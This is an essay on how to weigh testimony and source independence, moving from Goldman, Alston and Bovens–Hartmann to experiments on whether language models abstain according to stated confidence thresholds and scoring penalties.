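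Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can sometimes check whether an astronomer has been right, because a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious to her later. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day, anyone standing in the street there will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't understand how it works. Goldman admits that this doesn't help a juror, who can't investigate an expert witness's past. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and doubts that assessing the testifiers will reliably lead novices to better justified judgements.

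### When more believers count

Agreement from other experts is the hardest of the five kinds to interpret. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. For a second believer Y to add to the evidence of a first believer X, the following must hold:

P(Y believes the claim | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y believes the claim | X believes it and it is false)

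Y's agreement with X can add no evidence even if Y doesn't always follow X. If Y adopts 80% of X's true opinions and 80% of X's false ones, Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong, so its agreement adds nothing.

Y can satisfy the condition by reaching the belief independently, for example by running a separate experiment. Y can also satisfy it by checking X's reasons for faults and accepting the claim only after finding none. So a newspaper that learns of a claim from a press release can add evidence if it investigates the claim and would have dropped the story if it were false.

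An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and five newspapers report it. Each newspaper has a 75% chance of reporting the claim if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false, so each report, taken alone, triples the odds. A 95% threshold corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

| How the five reports are related | Odds after all five | Probability | Passes 95%? |
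|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1 | 99.6% | Yes |
| One original; four others investigate it and print it 90% of the time if true, 60% if false | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 15 to 1 | 93.8% | No |
| One original and four copies | 3 to 1 | 75% | No |

The copied claim passes only if the reader miscounts the copies as independent. The reader may also not know how the reports are related. Suppose it initially gave a 10% chance that four of the newspapers would copy the fifth and a 90% chance that all five would work independently. After five matching reports, the odds that the claim is true are about 11 to 1, or 92%, and the claim still fails. It passes only if the reader's initial estimate of the chance of copying is below about 5%. The estimate must be that low because five independent newspapers would all report a false claim only about once in a thousand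 times, whereas copying newspapers would do so a quarter of the time. If the claim is false, the newspapers are therefore much more likely to agree because of copying than by coincidence.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same third party. The calculation supports him, since even a modest chance of copying can keep a claim below a strict threshold. So a reader has to consider the possibility of copying even when no one mentions it.

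### Sources that vouch for themselves

A source's track record is useful only if the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston discussed arguments in which someone infers that a source is reliable from the truth of its past reports, but knows they were true only by relying on that source. Such an argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. Alston thought it could still justify belief if the source was in fact reliable, but he recognised that the same pattern would support a crystal ball whose owner checks its readings by consulting it again.

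Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) gives the best-known example of what philosophers call bootstrapping. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about her gauge. Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) showed that the problem threatens any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before one knows that it is reliable. Anti-reductionism about testimony is such a theory.

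Probability shows what is wrong with the record. Whether the gauge works or has stuck at "full", Roxanne will find that it agrees with itself:

P(perfect record | the gauge works) = P(perfect record | the gauge is stuck) = 1

The two probabilities are equal, so even a thousand readings do not change the odds. Measuring the fuel with a dipstick would test the readings, because the measurement could differ from them.

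James Van Cleve replied in 2003 that some bootstrapping is unavoidable, because every check ultimately relies on an unchecked source and the alternative is to doubt everything. He may be right about perception as a whole, but his argument doesn't justify trusting a particular newspaper based on its own archive, since a newspaper can be checked in other ways.

Language models can easily make Roxanne's mistake. Suppose a model learned the Ostrey figure in training and then retrieves a page that gives the same figure. The page appears to confirm the figure, but if the page and the training source both trace back to the press release, the model may count one report as two. It is a similar error to sample five answers from the same model and treat their agreement as confirmation of the fact.

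### Learning who is reliable from the reports themselves

A reader can test sources that have no established record by checking whether their accounts cohere. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that witnesses who are individually untrustworthy can together make a story very probable if they tell it independently. If two witnesses who have never spoken give the same four-digit number for a getaway car, coincidence is a poor explanation, because two random guesses would match only once in 10,000 times.

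In one model from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), each source either always tells the truth or answers at random, and the reader doesn't know which. Suppose the two types are equally likely, and a random source affirms the claim half the time. A source then affirms a true claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and a false one with probability 0.25, as with the newspapers above.

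The reader can now learn about the sources, as well as the claim, from their agreement. After one report, the claim has a probability of 75% and the source's chance of being a truth-teller is still 50%. When a second, independent source agrees, the probability of the claim rises to 90% and each source's chance of being a truth-teller rises to 60%. After five sources agree, these probabilities are 99.6% and 66%. The reader then has good reason to trust these sources more on the next question, even though no one has checked the facts directly.

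The conclusion depends on the sources being independent, and a reader that wrongly assumes they are can misjudge the sources as well as the claim. Suppose four sources affirm the claim and a fifth denies it. If all five are independent, the claim has a probability of 96%, and the dissenter's chance of being a truth-teller falls from 50% to about 2%. But if the four are copies of one report, the reader has only one independent report on each side. The claim should then stay at 50%, and the dissenter's chance of being a truth-teller should fall only to 33%. A reader that counts the copies as independent will wrongly accept the claim and distrust the dissenter, perhaps on other subjects too.

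Consistent errors cause another failure. Two camps of sources might disagree on fifty questions, with complete agreement inside each camp. The model treats unreliable sources' errors as random, which makes fifty shared errors extremely unlikely, so it favours the larger camp. In real disputes, people share errors because they read the same authors or have the same interests. Once the model allows for this, the reports fit either camp being right equally well. A reader that had no preference beforehand still has none, and fifty more questions of the same sort won't help. The small models described earlier that trained on coherent false solutions were in much the same position. Even one question that the reader can answer without relying on either camp would help.

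Bovens and Hartmann also prove that no measure of coherence can rank all sets of reports so that, other things being equal, the more coherent set is always more probable.

### A reader with only text

Some philosophers would say that these questions don't apply to language models. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, argue that such systems produce text with no concern for whether it is true. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that training to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs, since keeping track of what is true could help a model predict what people write. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does this. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two existing methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity and found that both failed on changes as simple as adding "not".

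A model may be able to think and talk about the world without senses. David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a being without senses could think. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words could refer to things through their history of use in a community, much as people refer to Aristotle without having met him. But being able to refer to the children of Ostrey gives a model no evidence about their asthma.

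A person also learned most of what she knows by reading, but she can test some of it. Reid described children handling everything over and over, and thought this a "serious and important study" because it taught them to use their eyes properly. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel soon finds out whether it is there. A model that gives or receives directions in text doesn't walk down the road, so it never learns whether they were right unless someone reports back. It also can't observe the speaker's tone of voice and manner, which hearers monitor on Fricker's account, though if Michaelian is right, this matters little.

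Coady's dilemma is therefore sharper for a model with no tools than it is for people, because the model has no observations of Ostrey at all. Global reductionism would leave it with almost no right to believe any ordinary fact. Burge's principle is more permissive, but it depends on normal conditions, and it is unclear what those are for a system that learned from advertisements, fiction and propaganda as well as encyclopedias. Fricker's local approach seems the most useful because it lets a reader check some testimony against other testimony, as long as the check doesn't depend on the source in question. A text-only reader can do that if its texts have different origins. In the eclipse example, thousands of posts saying that the sky over Santa Fe had gone dark would be testimony, but they would not derive from the astronomer's forecast.

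A model can check some claims by reasoning instead of relying on testimony. It can confirm that a proof is valid, or that two figures in a report are inconsistent, without trusting anyone's honesty. Its reasoning can still go wrong, so software that runs a calculation or verifies a proof is a valuable second check, because it isn't prone to the same mistakes.

A calculation can also show that a true figure is weak evidence. Suppose the one-third fall in Ostrey was from 12 admissions to 8. If admissions vary as counts of rare, unrelated events usually do, the difference between two winters has a standard deviation of about √(12 + 8), or 4.5, even if the underlying rate stays the same, so a fall of 4 would be unremarkable. Both counts still come from the health office, so the calculation can test what the office inferred from them but not whether it reported them honestly.

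Other tools vary in how much independence they provide. A web search mostly returns more testimony. Daily temperature records would be a better check on the stove-makers' objection, if the people who keep them have no stake in the ban. A sensor or camera connected to the model would come closest to perception, but someone would still have to maintain it and accurately describe what it measures.

Resolved predictions give a reader who has only text something like Goldman's track records. Suppose a source is either right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss. Each correct yes-or-no prediction multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and six in a row multiply them by about 34. The source must have made the predictions before the outcomes were known, and they must be hard enough that an ignorant source would often be wrong. The reader must also learn the outcomes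 from a different source. If the health office predicts next winter's admissions and then publishes the only count, a reader who relies on that count is checking the office against itself, as Roxanne did with her gauge. A count published by the hospital would be better.

Many disputed claims are about what caused past events and have no date on which the answer becomes obvious. The health office could still make its claim testable if, before the next town bans wood stoves, it forecast how far admissions there will fall compared with similar towns without a ban.

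## Whether models act on a threshold they are given

A model may judge correctly how well a claim is supported and still assert the claim when its instructions rule that out. To study whether models apply a threshold separately from how well they judge support, researchers use trivia and exam questions, which have an answer key and little dispute about sources. They measure the model's confidence in each answer, state a threshold or a penalty for errors, and see which questions the model then answers.

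A model can abstain more often without obeying the threshold it is given. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 questions at a threshold of 50%, and a different set of 90 at a threshold of 90%. It looks cautious both times, but it must have answered some questions at the stricter threshold that it declined at the looser one. If its confidence in each answer stayed the same, it could not have been following both thresholds.

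Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, bases two checks on this idea. If the model's confidence in each answer stays the same, raising the threshold should never increase coverage, and the model should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. These checks can show that a model isn't applying the threshold, but not that it is, because a model that always abstains passes both.

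### How confidence affects abstention

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test, which had four phases, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each one four possible answers.

In phase one, the models had to choose an answer, and GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. They had used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match its accuracy, so the study's "confidence" is better calibrated than the model's raw probabilities.

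Phase two added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the model it was better to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Each extra 10 points of confidence in phase one lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how much relevant text was available on Wikipedia.

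These abstentions were nevertheless poorly targeted. GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers as in phase one, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

Phase three tested whether a model's confidence causally affects its decision to abstain, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with its activity on 25 where it did so only slightly. While Gemma processed 500 new questions, they added the average difference to its activity to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions when its activity was left unchanged, 7.0% with the largest addition and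 66.5% with the largest subtraction.

This is good evidence that an internal state present before the answer controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. The difference between the groups may therefore partly represent a preference for answering, which would reduce abstention. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, but that shift is very close to the decision itself, because the model normally picks the most probable option.

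The researchers also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to rate its phase-one answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did. They still improved the prediction of when the model would abstain, in all four models analysed. No single measure of confidence seems to capture everything that affects the decision. (The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase two.)

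### What a stated number changes

In phase four, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if that confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The threshold and the model's confidence had about equally large effects on whether it answered.

The researchers fitted a curve to these decisions. Leaving out a small term for the difficulty of the question, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when

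threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. An obedient model would switch when the threshold equals its confidence.

| Confidence in the answer | Threshold at which an obedient model switches | Threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

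The multiplier of 1.80 means GPT-4o gave its own confidence too much weight relative to the threshold it was given, since one extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold. The large negative constant means it was also too ready to abstain. Together, they made GPT-4o too cautious at every level of confidence, especially when its confidence was low.

GPT-4o also switched from answering to abstaining very gradually. According to the fitted curve, when its confidence was 80%, it would abstain 20% of the time at a threshold of about 3%, and 80% of the time only at a threshold of about 89%. A model that followed the threshold would switch from never abstaining to always abstaining when the threshold passed 80%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%. The questions had four options, so even a random guess would be right 25% of the time,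 and the model had no reason to abstain.

The other models weighed the two numbers differently. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. DeepSeek's value is close to the ideal of 1, but a model with that multiplier can still be too cautious or switch too gradually.

With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain every time. That paraphrase lists the same steps in the same order as the original, but with wording such as "should your confidence be above" instead of "if you are more than". A developer who tried only the original prompt would have concluded that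 Gemma could not follow a threshold.

### Penalties for wrong answers

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested stronger models on free-form questions. It calls a question open-rubric if the prompt states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA, with thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose.

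At a threshold of 50%, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The table shows this score with and without the rule in the prompt. In the last column, the model also answered each question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they were inconsistent.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
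| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, most of all Grok 4. But at thresholds of 75 and 90%, all four had negative scores without the consistency check, and each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The score for a threshold t can be written as

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t) / (1 − t)

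A negative score at 75% therefore means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model chose to give were right.

The paper reasonably calls this result overconfidence, but it did not measure the models' confidence in each answer, so it can't distinguish a bad estimate of how likely an answer is to be right from a failure to compare that estimate with the threshold. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time could make the comparison perfectly and still score badly.

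The same paper shows how much a scoring rule can change abstention. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 6, so nearly all the extra answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, which is very different from GPT-4o's behaviour in the multiple-choice test.

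In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to state their confidence and either answer or abstain. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. A penalty of 100 implies a threshold of 99%, but the prompt didn't give the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

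The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. The next table shows results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The results are averaged over penalties of 10 or more, which imply thresholds of at least 91%. The researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty so that large penalties would not dominate the average. A model that always abstains scores zero. For the last column, they ignored the model's own decision and applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

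| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest example of a model failing to compare its confidence with the threshold. Its stated confidence averaged about 51%, and it usually answered even though the penalties justified answering only at 91% or higher. Overconfidence can't explain this, because even the stated confidence was far too low to justify answering. Applying the threshold to stated confidence afterwards removed most of the loss for several models, but no model in the table rose above zero because their stated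 confidence was much too high on these questions.

The prompt's wording may have encouraged the models to answer. After the scoring rule, the prompt included the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could easily take as the main instruction. A second version added instructions to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

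### Abstention without obedience

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of the reply format. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. The prompts used the open-rubric experiment's wording for the threshold, and some added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

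At a threshold of 75%, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, whereas a model following the threshold would abstain more. The table adds four of the other models Moon tested.

| Model | No rule | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 50% threshold, with the line | 90% threshold, with the line |
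|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 main versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The higher threshold added just 3 points to Phi-4's abstention rate, even though that rate was only 38% with the line and so had much more room to rise than a rate of 93%.

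A model can follow the threshold and still abstain at a constant rate. If its confidence is below 50% on nearly every question, it should decline nearly all of them at thresholds of 50, 75 and 90%. The models' behaviour mostly fits this description with the added line, but not without it. Without the line, the models broke the second check on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model on as many as 40.1%, by declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

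Other changes in wording also had larger effects than changing the threshold. With the threshold held at 75%, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as a penalty in points, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when it was given no threshold, only a line allowing it to say "I don't know".

A model can score well without responding to the threshold. Without the added line, OLMo 2 32B scored clearly higher at a 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining, but it abstained about as often at 50% as at 90%. It abstained on the right questions, and at roughly the right rate for 75%, so a test at that threshold alone would have suggested that it was following the threshold.

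Moon then removed the need for the model to estimate its confidence. Moon showed the model its own answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% probability of being correct, gave it a threshold and asked it whether to answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. Moon compared such cases with cases where the right decision was the same under both thresholds. Raising the threshold reduced the probability of answering by only 3.7 percentage points more when the decision should have changed than when it should have stayed the same. For a model that always followed the threshold, the difference would be 100 points.

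So most of these small models could not compare the two numbers even when given both. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better, at 46 and 31 points. Yet the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers, as the table shows. A model may be able to compare two stated numbers and still not do so when it has to supply one itself.

### Splitting the decision into separate calls

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a similar gap in larger models. They gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions and a scoring rule. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6 to 42% of the time.

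The researchers then replaced the questions with a pure gamble among four boxes, with no information to distinguish them. Under the same payoffs, the models refused 93 to 99% of the time. They could identify a bad bet, but usually failed to when they also had to answer a question and judge their confidence.

Wu and colleagues divided the work into three tasks (answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs) and tried two ways of prompting for them. A stepwise prompt listed all three for the model to do in one reply, while prompt chaining used a separate call for each task and passed each result to the next call. The table shows average scores when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and refusing earned 0, which implies a threshold of 89%.

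| Prompt | Medical exam questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scoring rule stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Stepwise, one call | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Chained, three calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the rule or listing the steps hardly helped. Chaining helped a great deal, although refusing everything would still have scored higher than the average model on two of the three sets. GPT-4o improved most on the science questions, from −3.21 with the rule stated to −0.05 with chaining. Chaining also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the separate calls were useful even for models that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering.

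This seems to be because, with chaining, the models were far more likely to calculate the expected score of answering. In one example, a model with 95% confidence correctly calculated that answering was worth 0.55 points on average. In another reply at the same confidence, the model skipped the calculation and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain, which was false under those payoffs.

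Wu and colleagues found that a model asked to judge its confidence was usually better calibrated when it saw only the letter of its answer than when it also saw the reasoning. Showing only the letter also led to better final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. A persuasive explanation may make a wrong answer seem more certain.

Chaining hurts performance when guessing is worthwhile. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the models still refused some questions, and chaining lowered the average science score from 0.41 to 0.36. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases, but this requires the developer to know the stakes in advance.

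Prompting in a single call can also improve a model's choice of which questions to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked the model to state its confidence, specified payoffs for answering and abstaining, and gave general principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They tested this on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. After each abstention, they made the model guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

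GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions with no special instructions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, so most of the added abstentions avoided wrong answers. According to Zong and colleagues, the payoff for abstaining had the greatest effect, while asking the model for its confidence helped prevent indiscriminate abstention.

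But a model can get better at choosing which questions to answer without following the stated payoffs. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. When GPT-5 mini answered, it was right 64.5% of the time. It would have scored about 0.34 points per question, compared with 0.40 for always abstaining.

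A much simpler prompt, which asked for "I don't know" when uncertain, cut GPT-5 mini's coverage to 29% and would have earned about 0.45. Zong and colleagues consider this excessive abstention because it withheld more than half of the right answers, although it was the better policy under the payoffs stated in their own prompt. But the simple prompt has no threshold to adjust, and it made Llama-3-8B answer only 0.2% of questions.

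### Why some models respond and others do not

A model's ability clearly matters. Using the open-rubric wording on a later edition of SimpleQA, Moon found that the final versions of the four small models did not abstain detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the four frontier models in the original experiment did respond to higher thresholds. Size explains only part of this difference. Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models were nearly as unresponsive as the small ones, and Wang and colleagues found little response in models as recent as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

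Stating the threshold itself, rather than only the payoffs that imply it, probably helps a capable model. GPT-4o responded substantially to a percentage in the DeepMind experiment but improved very little when Wu and colleagues gave it only payoffs. The two experiments used different questions, so this is not a clean comparison, but a model given a penalty of 8 must first convert it to a threshold of 89%. Moon's small models did not reliably use a percentage either, so this conversion can't have been their main obstacle.

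The way a prompt presents abstention can matter more than either number. The DeepMind prompt made abstention one of five digits and described it as seeking advice from a model that knows the answers. Moon's added line made it one of only two permitted replies. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it was an exception to a request for the model's best answer. These differences could easily account for large differences in average abstention, so comparing rates across the experiments is a poor way to judge which model follows instructions more closely.

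Asking for confidence first is not enough. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from getting a confidence figure in the same reply, and the stepwise prompt in Wu and colleagues' experiment also failed. A separate call did help, in which the model was given the confidence and only had to make the decision. Moon's results suggest that a separate call would do little for a small model that can't compare two given numbers.

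The strongest models in these six experiments date from late 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do. A useful test of a newer model would vary the threshold and the reply format separately, and measure the model's confidence before telling it about either.

### Putting the comparison in software

A developer can avoid the problem by letting ordinary software apply the threshold. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it whether its answer was true. The probability the model gave to "true" was not a reliable estimate, so Moon adjusted it using questions with known answers. Software then released the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the prompt that added the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 main versions.

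| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Accuracy with the line | Coverage with software | Accuracy with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Coverage now falls as the threshold rises, as it must when software makes the comparison. The score clearly improved at 50%, where the prompted models had withheld many answers that were good enough. At the two stricter thresholds, the improvement was small or uncertain.

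The method depends heavily on the questions used to fit the conversion. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, the software released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than always abstaining. The software still compared every probability with the threshold correctly, but the probabilities were too high for the new questions.

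Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to make the comparison, using examples in which the model answered or abstained at thresholds of 50% and 90% according to the converted probability. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold and none at 90%. At 30%, a looser threshold that it had not seen in training, it answered only 17%. It had learned to abstain in response to particular wordings without learning how the number should affect its decision.

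Training on four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never reversed itself on a question as the threshold rose. But at 75%, this version, which Moon trained only once, still didn't beat always abstaining. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt undid nearly all the caution both versions had learned, and they answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

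### Hedges and longer replies

Most replies to real users are sentences, which can fall between an answer and an abstention. The open-rubric paper says its three categories (right, wrong and abstaining) are deliberately simple and leave out phrases such as "I would guess".

Even recognising an abstention is difficult in free text. When Moon's prompts did not specify a reply format, the models abstained in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. In another 7.7%, they abstained without saying so in the first sentence. A simple rule that searched the first sentence for expressions like "I don't know" therefore missed almost every abstention in three of the four model families. On 60 replies where the rule and a language-model grader disagreed, the grader matched the final human-reviewed labels 87% of the time, while the rule matched them 10% of the time.

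A hedged answer may also follow an instruction even when these experiments count it as a violation. When GPT-5-nano answers a question and adds that it is 51% sure, Wang and colleagues score this as a full answer. But a user who reads the number has been warned, and someone who asked only that the model not assert weakly supported claims might accept that. On this view, the apparent disobedience in their experiment is partly due to how they scored the replies.

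The warning is useful only if it is accurate. For GPT-5-mini, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points on graduate science questions but 57 points on Humanity's Last Exam. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap rose from 6 to 51 points. Stated confidence was least reliable on the hardest questions, where a reader would need it most. Moon's small models were also overconfident. Most of them reported at least 90% confidence in nearly every answer, yet they were right on only 35 to 61% of questions when they had to answer all of them.

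Longer replies can leave out relevant evidence, which none of these six experiments measures because each question has one short answer. For example, a reply about the Ostrey stove ban might state the health office's figure with a suitable hedge but omit the mild winter. A grader checking only for an answer, an abstention or a confidence level would miss the omission.

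## What a threshold does on contested questions

A model could assert exactly the claims in which its confidence exceeds an evidentiary threshold and still do badly on contested questions. The threshold selects claims by confidence alone, so the results depend on how accurate that confidence is.

### Perfect obedience with skewed confidence

Suppose a model holds n(c) claims at confidence c, and a share r(c) of them is true. At a threshold of t, the accuracy of what it asserts is

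accuracy = [sum of n(c) × r(c) for all c above t] / [sum of n(c) for all c above t]

The threshold determines which claims enter the two sums but does not change r(c). If the model is 90% confident in a group of claims of which 60% are true, its assertions will contain the same error.

Calibration does not rule this out. In the following invented example, the model holds 1,000 claims at 90% confidence and 400 at 60%.

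| Confidence | Kind of claim | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Settled | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| 90% | Contested, favoured by the training text | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | Settled | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 60% | Contested, disfavoured by the training text | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at both confidence levels, since 900 of the 1,000 claims at 90% are true, as are 240 of the 400 at 60%. With a threshold of 80%, it asserts only the first 1,000 claims, 90% of which are true, as a user would expect. But only 60% of the contested claims it asserts are true, compared with 90% of the contested claims it withholds. Someone who asks only about contested topics therefore hears 40 false claims in every 100.

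A different threshold would not help. Below 60%, the model asserts the claims in both contested groups. At 90% or above, it asserts none of them, and in between it asserts only those in the worse group. Its discrimination score is 70% overall but 30% among the contested claims alone, which is worse than guessing, so a test that mixed all 1,400 claims would not reveal the problem.

If the model instead had 60% confidence in the first contested group and 90% in the second, the same threshold would lead it to assert the second group and not the first. It would still assert 1,000 claims, and 93% would be true.

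The example is extreme, but a moderate skew can have the same effect. A claim with a 90% chance of being true falls below an 80% threshold if the model underestimates that chance by more than 10 points. The experiments on training text showed that a model's confidence in a claim tends to follow how often and how consistently people state it, so a skew towards the side that publishes more is plausible. A developer could look for this skew by checking calibration separately on contested claims, but would first need to know which of those claims are true.

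### Calibration without an answer key

When a question has no answer key, researchers usually ask several people and treat the majority's answer as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* why this fails as a way to test calibration. Suppose 60% of careful readers think one sentence implies another and 40% think it doesn't. A model that predicts exactly this split has 60% confidence in the majority answer. The calibration test counts the majority answer as right every time, so it scores the model as badly underconfident.

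They demonstrated this on sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. An imaginary model that perfectly reproduced the split in human judgments had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had one of 0.14. A standard correction, which rescales a model's probabilities to match its accuracy, reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03. Yet the average distance between its probabilities and the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

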